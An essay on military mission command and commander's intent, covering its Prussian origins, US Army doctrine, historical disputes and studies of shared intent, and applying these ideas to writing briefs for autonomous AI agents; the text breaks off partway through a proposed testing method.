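# Military mission command and commander's intent as a model for autonomous AI agents

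## What mission command is and where it came from

Mission command is a way of running an army in which a superior sets an operation's purpose and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve them. It developed in nineteenth-century Prussia, and many Western armies now say they follow it. It addresses the general problem that people carrying out orders run into situations their superiors did not foresee, such as a bridge that is down, an enemy that has moved, or fuel that runs out a day early. Asking for instructions each time would greatly slow the operation, but subordinates who never ask will sooner or later do something their commander would have forbidden.

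People who hand work to AI agents have the same difficulty. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and finds two thousand records that belong to no known customer. It can guess, or it can check in, which means stopping to ask a question or get approval from the person who assigned the job. Check-ins matter little in a ten-minute job, but they matter more now, in late 2026, because the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more (the agent itself may need far less time). An agent that stops at every surprise in a job of that size ties up a person to answer it, and one that never stops can carry an early mistake through the rest of the work.

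### Why armies delegate

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines mission command as an approach to command that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Its opposite is detailed command, in which superiors prescribe both the goal and the method, and subordinates ask before changing the method. The French army of 1940 came close to detailed command. Its doctrine called for "methodical battle", in which senior commanders planned and synchronized fire and movement from above. This could work only with excellent communications, a good view of the situation and an enemy who moved just as deliberately, but in May 1940 the Germans moved faster.

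The U.S. Army justifies delegation by arguing that no single person "is ever sufficiently informed to make every important decision" or can keep up with the number of decisions that combat demands. Subordinates on the spot often understand the fight better and can act before an opportunity passes. Commanders at a higher echelon (a level in the chain of command, such as company, battalion or brigade) should therefore leave the details of the current fight to those below them and think about the next one. They still keep certain decisions for themselves and stay responsible for whatever their subordinates do with the authority delegated to them.

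Both halves of this reasoning apply fairly well to AI agents. An agent that has just read a thousand files knows more of their detail than its user does, and a user running several agents cannot make every small decision. The military has a further reason that applies poorly to agents, which is that an army that relies on local judgement suffers less when soldiers lose contact with their headquarters. An agent working on a computer can nearly always message its user, but the user's attention is limited.

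### Prussia and Moltke

The usual account of mission command begins with Napoleon's crushing defeat of the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, quotes a description of Jena that compares the two armies. Marshal Ney arrived and pushed his troops into the French line without orders, then got so far ahead that neighbouring troops had to fight their way up to rescue him. The Prussian infantry who came to help halted within range of the French skirmishers and formed line as if on parade.

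The reformers who followed, chiefly Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, created a General Staff and began educating officers to act independently, partly because armies had grown too big for one man to direct from a hilltop. The drill regulations of 1812 told skirmishers that they would mostly be on their own and would need judgement and cunning. But the 1847 edition was nearly twice as long and, in Sonnenberger's reading, a step back towards mechanical forms.

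Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the General Staff in 1857, argued for short orders. In *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the historian Jörg Muth traces this argument to the staff war games of 1858, where the quantity of paper appalled Moltke. Moltke told his officers that an order should, as a rule, contain only what subordinates cannot work out for themselves. He reasoned that a plan holds good until the first meeting with the enemy's main force. After that, every large encounter creates a new situation that detailed instructions written beforehand no longer fit. He also thought that commanders who keep intervening in person gain much less than they suppose, because they take over other people's work and take on more tasks than they can finish.

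By 1869 this had become an instruction to the commanders of large units: "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." Each level below was to add whatever precision seemed necessary. Moltke still took plans seriously. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) pairs his famous remark about plans with one that officers quote less often, in which he called it a serious matter to abandon a settled plan without pressing need.

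The infantry regulations of 1888 turned the idea into rules for small units. They required a battalion commander to give his companies missions and to intervene directly only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake might turn the battle in the wrong direction. Emperor William II signed a foreword threatening to retire officers who restricted the latitude the regulations allowed. Many officers disliked the change. Critics known as "normal-tacticians" wanted binding formations and procedures because they thought an infantry attack under modern fire was too complicated to leave to dozens of separate judgements. The argument continued until the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the regulations of 1906 confirmed the freer method, by then called Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics". *Truppenführung*, the army's 1933 manual on leading troops, treated the principle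 as settled. It warned that excessively detailed orders would make an attack slower and weaker, and it called for plain language in preference to correct form.

### Adoption in the West

The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 already said that "an order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate" and told officers to stress the object and leave the means open. Practice later moved away from this approach, and in the 1970s American commanders tended to make decisions at higher levels. The failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran helped persuade the Army to give more authority to commanders on the scene. Its 1982 operations manual introduced the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, modeled on German practice. A later field manual, FM 6-0, made mission command the Army's general concept of command and control.

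The Army then came to use the term too broadly. By 2012 "mission command" meant a philosophy, a set of staff functions and the system that supported them, and the Army had dropped the older phrase "command and control" altogether. Leaders came to different understandings of what the doctrine required. The 2019 revision restored "command and control" for the general function and kept "mission command" for the approach. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) announced its release that August. The revised manual also implements NATO agreement 2199 on the command and control of allied land forces. The manual still appears to be in force, although the Army updated its main operations manual, FM 3-0, in March 2025, according to *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (U.S. Army, 2026).

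The U.S. Army rests mission command on seven principles:

- Competence: commanders, subordinates and teams know their jobs, and commanders keep checking that they do.
- Mutual trust: commanders and subordinates have grounds to rely on one another.
- Shared understanding: everyone sees the situation, the purpose and the main problems in much the same way.
- Commander's intent: the commander states briefly why the operation is happening and what should be true at the end of it.
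- Mission orders: orders give the result to achieve and leave out how to achieve it.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates have a duty to act within the intent when their orders no longer fit.
- Risk acceptance: commanders weigh the dangers, reduce what they can, and then act without waiting for certainty.

The 2012 edition had six principles, and competence was added later. Some of the principles take little time to apply. A commander can write a statement of intent in an afternoon, and a user can write one for an AI agent in minutes. But soldiers need years of training and serving together to develop competence, trust and shared understanding, and it is much less clear what would replace these when the subordinate is a machine.

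### The dispute over the German record

Historians disagree about how much of the German army practiced mission command, though advocates often cite that army as proof that the approach works.

Muth, the firmest believer in Auftragstaktik, holds that it was the main reason German officers out-commanded their opponents in most tactical battles of the Second World War. In one of his examples, taken from an American intelligence report, a US regiment with overwhelming artillery and close air support needed three days to take a position from an understrength battalion that the Germans had patched together from three broken units. The battalion's commander was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had taken over two days before, after all his superiors had died. The example is better evidence of how well the German army trained its lieutenants than of how freely their superiors let them choose their methods.

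The evidence that the German army practised mission command in the First World War looks weak. Jonathan Boff, a historian of the Western Front, argues in Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command* that from the division upwards it was a fiction. The supreme headquarters alternated between losing control and micromanaging. It came near the ideal only for a few months after Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took charge in August 1916, and Ludendorff ended up telling front-line divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries. Boff also argues that because the army wrongly believed it practised mission command, its commanders never quite knew the limits of their authority, and they made worse decisions and fought less well as a result. This suggests that giving subordinates freedom only on paper may be worse than giving them none.

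The most detailed evidence on the Second World War comes from the historian Marco Sigg, whose German-language study David Stahel summarizes in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*. Sigg followed three German divisions and found that officers at the tactical level seldom acted without consulting a superior. In 1944 a training chief put adherence to orders at 95 per cent. Better radio and leading from the front let senior officers direct their subordinates closely. Between the wars, German officers had argued over whether radio removed the need for so much independence. Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, which may have left them less room for initiative than an advance would have.

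Sigg found the opposite fault among senior commanders, who insisted on their freedom even when this meant going against the intent of their orders. He blames ambition, rivalry and resentment of authority. Some lower-level leaders also overreached. During the approach through the Ardennes in May 1940, they made their own decisions about movement on crowded roads, and General Ewald von Kleist warned that he would punish offenders with death if matters got worse.

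Boff allows that the method may have worked for platoon and company commanders but denies that it worked for divisions, whereas Sigg finds little of it at the lower levels and too much at the top. They studied different wars, which may explain the difference. On either account, it is hard to find a period when the army worked to intent at every level, and Stahel rejects the idea of a golden age.

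Historians disagree about when mission command began. Muth traces it to the seventeenth century and Sonnenberger to the reforms after 1806. Stahel, who follows the German scholar Stephan Leistenschneider, prefers 1858, when Prince William, as regent, issued an order warning superiors against intervening too soon. War on the Rocks cites Robert Citino's well-known book *The German Way of War* to support the view that much of the talk about Auftragstaktik is myth, while Stahel cites the same book as a history of an unbroken tradition.

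Writers also disagree about whether the modern doctrine resembles the old practice. Muth thinks that the American version exists "only on paper", because the Army borrowed the term without reforming how it selects and educates officers. Lythgoe, a US Army officer, replies that such critics misunderstand Auftragstaktik, since they equate it with delegating decisions to the lowest possible level. His example is the crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed it at length before the campaign, and one division's order included a centralized timetable for its artillery. The commander of that division then pressed on by night without orders, the kind of boldness that admirers of the Germans celebrate. This left his men exposed in a narrow wedge with no tanks, until Guderian and his staff hurriedly organized armour to support them.

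The scale of war has changed too. Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider* argues that older armies could let subordinates act almost independently because their operations were limited in scope, and that mission command today differs significantly from what those armies practiced. Sigg would treat the older and modern practices as entirely separate. The German army before 1945 valued Auftragstaktik purely for its military effect, while today's Bundeswehr also justifies it on ethical and legal grounds, as the form of leadership that suits a citizen in uniform. If he is right, the victories of 1866 and 1940 are weak evidence for the doctrine in the 2019 American manual, and a better test is how well each part of that doctrine works among soldiers today.

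## What a statement of intent contains

The U.S. Army expects a commander's intent to describe success clearly enough that subordinates can achieve the result the commander wants without further orders, even after the plan has failed. Commanders may choose the format, but according to the magazine Armchair General, American commanders since the late 1990s have generally used three parts: the purpose, the key tasks and the end state.

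### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The purpose is the broader reason for the operation, beyond the unit's own task. A unit's mission statement already gives an immediate reason. For example, a company might be ordered to take a bridge so that its brigade can cross a river. The U.S. Army tells commanders not to repeat that reason in the intent, but to explain how the operation serves the plans of the headquarters above. Here, the wider purpose might be to cut off an enemy retreat. If the company finds the bridge destroyed, its commander knows from the mission statement to look for a ford. But the commander needs the wider purpose to recognize that the crossing may no longer be worth many lives if the enemy has already escaped.

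Key tasks are the things that the force as a whole, rather than any particular unit, must do to reach the end state, such as holding certain ground or having a certain effect on the enemy. Subordinates rely on them when the concept of operations (the commander's outline of how the fight should go) no longer fits the situation, so commanders attach a purpose to each one. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, staffs routinely struggle to tell key tasks from critical tasks, essential tasks and tactical mission tasks. The article proposes the heading "Approach" instead, with a short list of tasks or effects and the purpose or importance of each.

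The end state is a set of conditions covering the commander's own force, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. A fictional example in Armchair General covers all four. The defenders must defeat an invading army north of a line on the map and let no battalion-sized force break through. The crossings over the Kansas River must remain usable, and civilians must not be where they would hinder later movements. The defenders must also have enough strength left to meet the next enemy wave, or to attack with one brigade within 12 hours. A subordinate told only to "defeat the invading army" might use up the whole force doing it.

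The Marines have weighted the parts differently. The definition in the Marine Corps Association's *commanders intent defined* requires an end state but makes the purpose optional. This seems a mistake. Subordinates can use the end state to judge when they have finished, but if they can achieve only part of it, they need the purpose to decide which part to pursue.

### Short enough to remember

The U.S. Army advises that an intent statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two echelons down, which for a brigade commander means the companies, should be able to remember it easily and understand it without the rest of the order. A company under fire cannot stop to read the brigade's order, and if it has lost touch with its battalion, the brigade commander's intent may be the best guidance it has. Commanders are supposed to write the paragraph themselves and deliver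 it in person where they can, so that subordinates can ask questions about it on the spot. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British and Indian troops in Burma in the Second World War, left the rest of his orders to his staff but always drafted the intention himself.

Each commander's intent also has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. A company's purpose then serves the battalion's, which serves the brigade's, so units that cannot talk to one another still work towards the same result. The U.S. Army offers Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman of April 1864 as a model. Grant wrote that he wanted all parts of the Union army to work together towards a common centre. He told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's war resources, but left the plan of campaign to him. Sherman promised in reply to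 keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. A general who cared only about his own task could have beaten Johnston slowly and let some of Johnston's troops leave to fight elsewhere.

A statement can be short and still useless. Armchair General criticizes one that calls for a rapid advance with violent and synchronized fires, because no commander would order the opposite. The magazine judges a statement by whether a subordinate could use it to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. Commanders then began writing statements that were too long, some of them two or three pages. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that company commanders at an Army training centre were issuing such lengthy guidance under that heading that it was hard to tell the intent from the concept of operations.

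### Mission orders

The intent is one part of a mission order, which leaves the method to the recipient. All U.S. Army orders, including mission orders, have the same five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and other support), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to communicate). The intent opens the execution paragraph, just before the concept of operations. In a mission order, the Army wants as few coordinating instructions as possible, and it wants each unit's task to cover who, what, when, where and why, with most emphasis on the why.

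A list of steps works until one of them turns out to be impossible or pointless. The subordinate then has to stop and ask, or guess what the list was meant to achieve. A subordinate who knows the purpose of a task can replace it with another that serves the same purpose. Moltke insisted that subordinates understand the object of an order so that they could pursue it even when conditions forced them to act differently than ordered.

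Mission orders still contain steps where timing matters. In an air assault, the flight and landing must be precisely synchronized, while the plan for fighting on the ground afterwards can be looser. The orders can also be short because they leave out anything the unit's standing procedures already cover. A 2018 critique published by NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, argues that American doctrine still gives tasks too much weight. It contends that in German-style mission command, the mission would simply be the objective, and the commander's intent would matter far more than the mission statement.

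### What commanders write

In the early 1990s, Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions under pressure, collected 97 intent statements. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and most had between 76 and 200. Many did not follow the Army's guidance on what to include.

One brigade commander, training at the National Training Center in California, took pride in writing clear statements of intent that followed doctrine. He began one well by giving its purpose, which was to protect the corps' rear and the build-up of forces behind it. Most of the rest was method. He told the light infantry which hill to secure and which corridor to block, told a task force how to envelop the enemy's advance guard, and explained where artillery and mines should push the enemy. A battalion that could not carry out its part therefore failed to meet the intent, even if it found another way to protect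 the corps.

At a later briefing in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify the battalion's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander picked out one job and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force could not get through. His answer gave the priority and the reason for it in a few words. But it covered only one job, so it would not have told the rest of the brigade much.

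Klein also worked out what a good statement should convey. Batista (2008), in *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)*, reproduces the list from Klein's book *Sources of Power*:

- the purpose of the task, meaning the higher-level goals
- the objective, as an image of the desired outcome
- the sequence of steps in the plan
- the rationale for the plan
- the key decisions that may come up
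- anti-goals, meaning outcomes to avoid
- constraints and other considerations

Not every statement needs all seven. Klein deliberately left out time and resources because he thought that people who hold to the original schedule and budget become too inflexible to adapt. In the U.S. Army's account of Auftragstaktik, the commander supplies a goal, the resources and a time frame. The two approaches are compatible if the timetable goes elsewhere in the order. But when a deadline is the whole point of a job, it belongs in the intent, along with its reason. Batista adds a shorter script, which Klein and the organizational theorist Karl Weick each credit to the other. Unlike Klein's list, it ends by inviting a reply. The leader explains what the team faces, what to do, why, and what to watch for, and then says, "Now, talk to me."

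Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, reports that Klein checked 35 statements of intent from brigade and battalion exercises against his list. Of these, 34 described the desired outcome, but only eight gave the higher-level goals. Anti-goals were the rarest item. More than a third of the text described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the order. The commanders had mostly left out the information that subordinates would need if the plan failed.

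Klein suspected that this was partly due to the exercise, in which nobody played the division or corps above, so there was little higher purpose to pass on. Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, suggests another explanation, which is that American commanders wanted a particular solution, and subordinates with little latitude do not need to know the context. He points to surveys in which Australian officers ranked the wider purpose third among the parts of an intent statement and British officers ranked it fourth. It came seventh in Klein's American statements. In another survey, of 30 British and 30 American officers, over 80 per cent of the British said that the higher commander's intent mattered most, and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent and about 30 per cent chose the task.

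Klein counted what officers wrote, while the Australian and British surveys asked officers what they thought was important, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. A count of British and Australian orders might have found the same gaps.

### Lee's order to Ewell

An order can also be so vague that the subordinate has to guess. On July 1, 1863, the first day of the Battle of Gettysburg, Robert E. Lee's Confederates drove Union troops through the town and onto Cemetery Hill. Richard Ewell, who had commanded one of Lee's corps for only about six weeks, had to decide whether to go after them. Lee wrote six months later that he had told Ewell to take the hill "if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement" until the rest of the army arrived (*Records Related to Franklin County Regiments*).

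The task and the limit conflicted, since an attack on a defended hill could easily start a general engagement. The order did not specify how important the hill was or which instruction took priority. Ewell in effect asked for clarification when he requested support from the neighbouring corps, but the reply repeated the order. According to HistoryNet's *Second-Guessing Dick Ewell*, he was told that the corps had no men to lend and that he should take the hill alone if possible, while still avoiding a general engagement.

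Ewell did not attack. In *Official Report of Lieut. General Richard Ewell*, he explained that he could not bring artillery to bear on the hill and that his men were worn out after twelve hours of marching and fighting. He planned to take Culp's Hill, which overlooked the Union position, with a fresh division, but a report of enemy troops on his flank delayed him and Union soldiers got there first. The Confederates suffered some 2,500 casualties in attacks on Culp's Hill over the next two days.

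Historians cannot be sure what Lee's order said, because no written copy seems to exist. Ewell remembered an instruction to attack if he "could do so to advantage", and he placed the warning about a general engagement earlier in the day, before most of his corps was fighting. Two staff officers brought him Lee's wishes that afternoon. One later agreed with Ewell's wording, while the other recalled that Lee could see the enemy retreating in confusion and thought Ewell needed only to press them to gain the heights. The second officer's version is closest to a statement of intent, because it includes Lee's view of the situation, but it is unclear whether Ewell heard it in those terms.

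After Lee's death, some of his former officers blamed Ewell for the defeat. Jubal Early, one of these officers, claimed that he had urged an attack on Cemetery Hill, but HistoryNet points out that Early had thought his men too tired that evening to occupy Culp's Hill while it was empty. HistoryNet defends Ewell and considers Lee's intent plain enough, as long as readers take the warning into account. Bednarski (2014), in *Revisiting Lieutenant General Richard S. Ewell's Decision not to Attack Cemetery Hill*, writes that opinion was against Ewell for about 130 years, seemed to shift in his favour in the 1990s, and has partly turned against him again since. Bednarski scored the decision against principles from Sun Tzu, the military theorist Antoine Jomini and a US Army manual, found that Ewell had followed 88 per cent of them, and judged the decision reasonable. The study helps to show that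 Ewell acted as a competent general, but it cannot establish what Lee wanted from him.

### A brief for an AI agent

The AI agent that is moving a company's customer records to a new database can serve as an illustrative example. Suppose that it has to finish overnight. As a list of steps, the brief might read:

1. At 10 p.m., set the website so that customers cannot change their details.
2. Export all records from the old database.
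3. Convert dates and phone numbers to the new format.
4. Import the records into the new database.
5. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
6. Connect the website to the new database and let customers make changes again.

As a statement of intent with limits, it might read:

- Purpose: The supplier of the old database will stop supporting it in three months, and our support staff need each customer's full history to answer calls. A delay of a few nights would cost little. Wrong or missing records would cost a lot.
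- Key tasks: Copy every customer's record and history, so that staff lose nothing. Compare the copies with the originals, so that staff can rely on them. Keep the old database ready to use, so that we can go back to it.
- End state: At 7 a.m., when staff start work, they can find and edit every customer's record in one database, old or new. The database manager has a list of anything you could not place.
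- Limits: Do not change or delete any record in the old database. Do not send customer data outside the company. Do not contact customers.

The second brief has about 140 words, well within the usual range of Klein's statements. The two versions would leave an agent in different positions when something unexpected happened:

| Surprise | With the list of steps | With the statement of intent |
|---|---|---|
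| The copying will take until noon | The agent runs past 7 a.m. or stops to ask | It puts the old database back into use before 7 a.m. and finishes another night |
| 2,000 records belong to no known customer | It copies them, and the totals match | It leaves them in the old database and lists them for the manager |
| The new database cuts long histories short | The totals still match, so it may never notice | It finds the loss when it compares the copies with the originals |
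| The fastest conversion tool runs on another company's server | No step rules the tool out | The limits rule it out |
| Customers try to change their details during the copying | Step 1 prevents this | The agent has to think of preventing it |
| An unknown account is downloading customer records | It has no guidance and should ask | It has no guidance and should ask |

A careful reader would reach these answers, but only experiments can show whether agents would too. The list of steps does better in one row because some actions have to happen in a fixed order, which is also why an air assault needs a timetable for its landing. A sensible user would add step 1 to the second brief.

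Neither brief covers the unknown account, which may be a theft in progress. A good employee would know to wake someone. Stewart cites the Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare a commander's intent to an iceberg. The stated part is the tip, and the much larger part below the water is the personal, military and cultural expectations that subordinates use to interpret it. An AI agent may treat a data theft as urgent and leave 2,000 stray records until morning without being told to, but someone has to tell it whom this company wants it to call at 3 a.m.

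## Checking that subordinates understood the intent

Commanders are poor judges of whether their own statements of intent are clear, because they already know what they meant. Armies therefore have subordinates explain the intent back to the commander before anyone moves.

In a confirmation brief, a subordinate who has just received an order describes the intent, the unit's task and how that task fits with those of neighbouring units. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the senior commander can also use the brief to find gaps in the plan. Subordinates give a backbrief later, once they have made their own plans, to explain how they mean to carry out the mission. In a full rehearsal, units act out the plan together on a map, a model of the terrain or the ground itself.

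These checks catch different mistakes. Take the company that has to capture a bridge so that its brigade can cross. A confirmation brief should expose a company commander who thinks the job is to blow up the bridge. A backbrief should expose one who understands the job but plans to shell the defenders so heavily that the bridge could no longer carry tanks. A rehearsal might reveal that the company will arrive ten minutes before the artillery stops firing at the bridge, which nobody would notice by looking at the company's plan or the artillery's plan alone.

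Units often skip the last of these. According to *Types of Rehearsals*, part of an Army newsletter from the early 1990s, 38 per cent of task forces at the combat training centres used backbriefs as their only rehearsal, although backbriefs catch fewer problems than hands-on practice. The Army manual appendix *Backbriefs* makes the same complaint and tells commanders to have the artillery plan physically acted out alongside troop movements. The habit has lasted, and in an article carried by Magzter, a senior artillery trainer at the National Training Center recalls telling visiting units for years, "That was a pretty good back-brief, but it sure wasn't a rehearsal."

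Even a good rehearsal mostly tests the plan that everyone expects to follow. The intent matters most when something disrupts that plan, such as a missing bridge, but a rehearsal shows what the company would do in that case only if somebody thinks to ask.

### Shattuck's study

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested what subordinates do in that position. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes his study of four active-duty battalions: two armour, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commanders and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs, and they briefed their plans back to the battalion commander. The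 battalion commanders knew the study was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

An investigator read all these orders and wrote two surprise situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their own mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had completed their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the statements of intent held enough information to guide a decision in both cases.

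*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) explains how the scoring worked. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video about how they would respond. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether their answers matched his own. Former battalion commanders also watched the recordings and commented.

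Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 as matches, or 53 per cent. The researchers then removed six. In three, the company commander had chosen to stay put, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the information he was given. In the other three, he had chosen something substantially different, but the battalion commander had counted it as a match because he was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the episodes. These officers had spent two weeks on planning and had given backbriefs, which is more preparation than many real operations allow.

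The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and its statement of intent, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent at all, and they went wrong in several ways:

- One decided to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have hit its flank on the way.
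- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had reports on enemy units but did not take them into account.
- Some stuck to their assigned mission although a major event nearby had put the larger purpose at risk.
- Some did not share their commander's definition of a doctrinal term such as "delay".

Only some of these are failures to understand the intent. The officer who misjudged the time needed to move may have known what his commander wanted, and a clearer statement of it would have helped him little.

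The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer did better. This is a little surprising, since advocates of mission command strongly emphasize shared experience, but 16 officers are too few to reveal anything except a strong link.

The headline figure has the same problem. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, sampling error alone would mean the true rate on the stricter count could be anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. Each officer supplied two episodes and each battalion commander judged eight, so the episodes were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

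A more basic problem is that Shattuck compared each response with the battalion commander's own answer. Stewart objects that this tests whether subordinates chose the same solution as their superior, when a different solution can still fall within the intent. The three lenient judgements support his objection, since the battalion commanders saw that the actions differed and accepted them anyway. Counting those three as successes, and still leaving out the coincidences, gives 14 matches out of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 responses that the commanders rejected may also have served the intent. Shattuck and Woods write that subordinates use the statement of intent to "bound the space of acceptable solutions", which implies that more than one solution is acceptable.

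The study also lacked a comparison group. Company commanders who had never seen the statement of intent might have matched their battalion commander just as often. A second battalion commander with the same order and reports might also have matched only about half the time, in which case 53 per cent is a reasonable rate for subordinates. The result is good evidence that a backbrief does not guarantee agreement about what to do after a surprise, but much weaker evidence about how often subordinates act against their commander's wishes.

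### Later attempts to measure shared intent

In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection *Command Intent* (2008), Stewart reviewed eight attempts to measure shared intent. One group of researchers proposed fixing the problem with Shattuck's standard by asking the senior commander a single question about a subordinate's orders: do they use the available forces to best serve my intent? Nobody had tried this when Stewart wrote.

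Peter Murphy, an Australian researcher, gave brigade commanders and their subordinates one-sentence descriptions of unexpected events during an army experiment in 2000 and had them rank four possible reactions. There were too few participants for a formal analysis, but in one case three subordinate commanders largely agreed on what to do and their superior disagreed with all of them. A commander who hears the same answer from every subordinate may conclude that they understood the intent, when they all misunderstood it in the same way.

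Andrew Leggatt used a quicker method in a multinational exercise with headquarters staff in several countries. More than 100 participants marked short statements as true or false descriptions of the commander's intent. Participants in countries where English is not the main language scored lower than the rest but were just as confident in their answers. Officers who do not know they have misunderstood have no reason to ask questions, so a commander cannot rely on questions to reveal misunderstandings.

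*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) used similar true-or-false statements in a simulated peace-enforcement operation with officers from Singapore and the United States. One group had email, text chat and a shared drive. The other also had video calls, internet telephony and maps that everyone could mark up, but it did worse, although the researchers had expected it to do better. The equipment may not have been the cause, because about two-thirds of the first group had served in peace or stability operations before, compared with 18 per cent of those in the second group who answered the question. The researchers also treated knowledge of the intent and awareness of the situation as interchangeable, so it is hard to tell which the scores reflect.

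Rankings give a finer measure than true-or-false answers. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people in a simulated law enforcement task rank possible courses of action by preference, then calculated the rank-order correlation between the commander's list and the subordinates'. The correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A subordinate whose second choice was the commander's first therefore gets some credit, whereas Shattuck's method would have recorded a failure.

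Winner and colleagues also compared two kinds of intent statement, one giving the actions the commander preferred and the other giving the values by which to choose between actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statement of values produced closer agreement. This makes sense, because a preference for particular actions is of little use once those actions are impossible. If a police chief says "block the north road first" and the road turns out to be flooded, the instruction doesn't help the officer decide what to do instead. Knowing that protecting bystanders matters more than catching the suspect does help. The finding also supports stating, as in the earlier example of a brief for an AI agent, that a delay would do little harm and missing records would do a lot.

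The wording of the intent may also matter. In *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams* (2013), Hayne, Troup and Li gave teams in a game one of two statements of intent, one of them worded with authority. They reasoned that people would remember an authoritative goal better, and that this would help team members form the same picture of the task and coordinate without instructions. Teams given the authoritative version did significantly better on measures of team process, or how well members work together. This does not show that they would choose what the commander wanted after a surprise, since a team can work well together towards the wrong goal.

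Researchers also tried to improve shared intent as well as measure it. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) designed a folding card that fits in a leader's notebook. With it, the leader makes up a scenario and asks a series of "what if" questions. For each question, the subordinates say what they would do and why, and the leader explains how far this fits his or her intent. In one sample scenario, a soldier comes back from leave and reports that he saw a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The leader asks whether the soldier should tell the husband, and whether the answer changes if the husband is about to go on leave himself.

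The researchers tried the card with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team answered a questionnaire, talked through a tactical scenario and a social one for 45 to 75 minutes, and answered a second set of questions. Subordinates' answers moved significantly closer to their leader's, the teams became more cohesive, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But the study had no control group, so an hour of conversation about anything might have had some of the same effect, particularly as some teams were made up of captains on a course, grouped at random by the researchers, with one picked to act as commander. The questionnaires also did not test whether anyone would act differently in the field. Still, the card costs almost nothing, and its "what if" questions cover the case that an ordinary backbrief tends to miss.

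### What the order leaves unsaid

The soldier with the awkward news from the bar would find no guidance in any operation order. Pigeau and McCann compare a commander's intent to an iceberg. The tip is explicit intent, which covers written and spoken orders and any questions and answers about them. The part below the water is implicit intent, which has a personal layer at the top, then a military layer of doctrine and tradition, and then a cultural layer that includes national interests and moral values. They think the cultural layer is the largest and most influential.

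On this view, a commander and a subordinate have common intent when they share the explicit part and whatever implicit part is relevant to the operation. They can share the explicit part in an afternoon. The implicit part takes far longer, because people pick it up by watching others, hearing them explain their beliefs and gradually adopting some of those beliefs. A confirmation brief checks the explicit part, which is the easier of the two to share.

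Leggatt's exercise offers some indirect support. The staff groups closest to the commander in the organization understood his intent best, because they were better than the others at rejecting false statements, though no better at recognizing true ones. Stewart suggests that rejecting false statements depends more on implicit intent, since commanders describe what they want in their orders and seldom mention what they do not want. The disagreement among officers in Shattuck's study about the meaning of "delay" shows that the military layer can differ even within one battalion.

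The theory has had little testing. In another chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection, David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski point out that nobody has shown that the layers differ in influence in the orderly way that Pigeau and McCann suppose. They also warn of a circular argument. Pigeau and McCann define command and control as establishing common intent to coordinate action, so the claim that good command depends on common intent could be true by definition. To avoid this, researchers need to measure common intent separately from how well a unit performs.

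### The same test for AI agents

An agent can give a fluent backbrief, but Shattuck's results suggest that a user should not take one as proof of what the agent will do after a surprise. (Whether the agent asks good questions beforehand is a separate matter.) His method would transfer to agents quite easily, with some repairs:

1. A user writes a brief with a purpose, an end state and limits, and the agent explains how it means to do the job.
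2. The testers prepare two surprises. One blocks the task but leaves the purpose within reach, and the other lets the task finish early.
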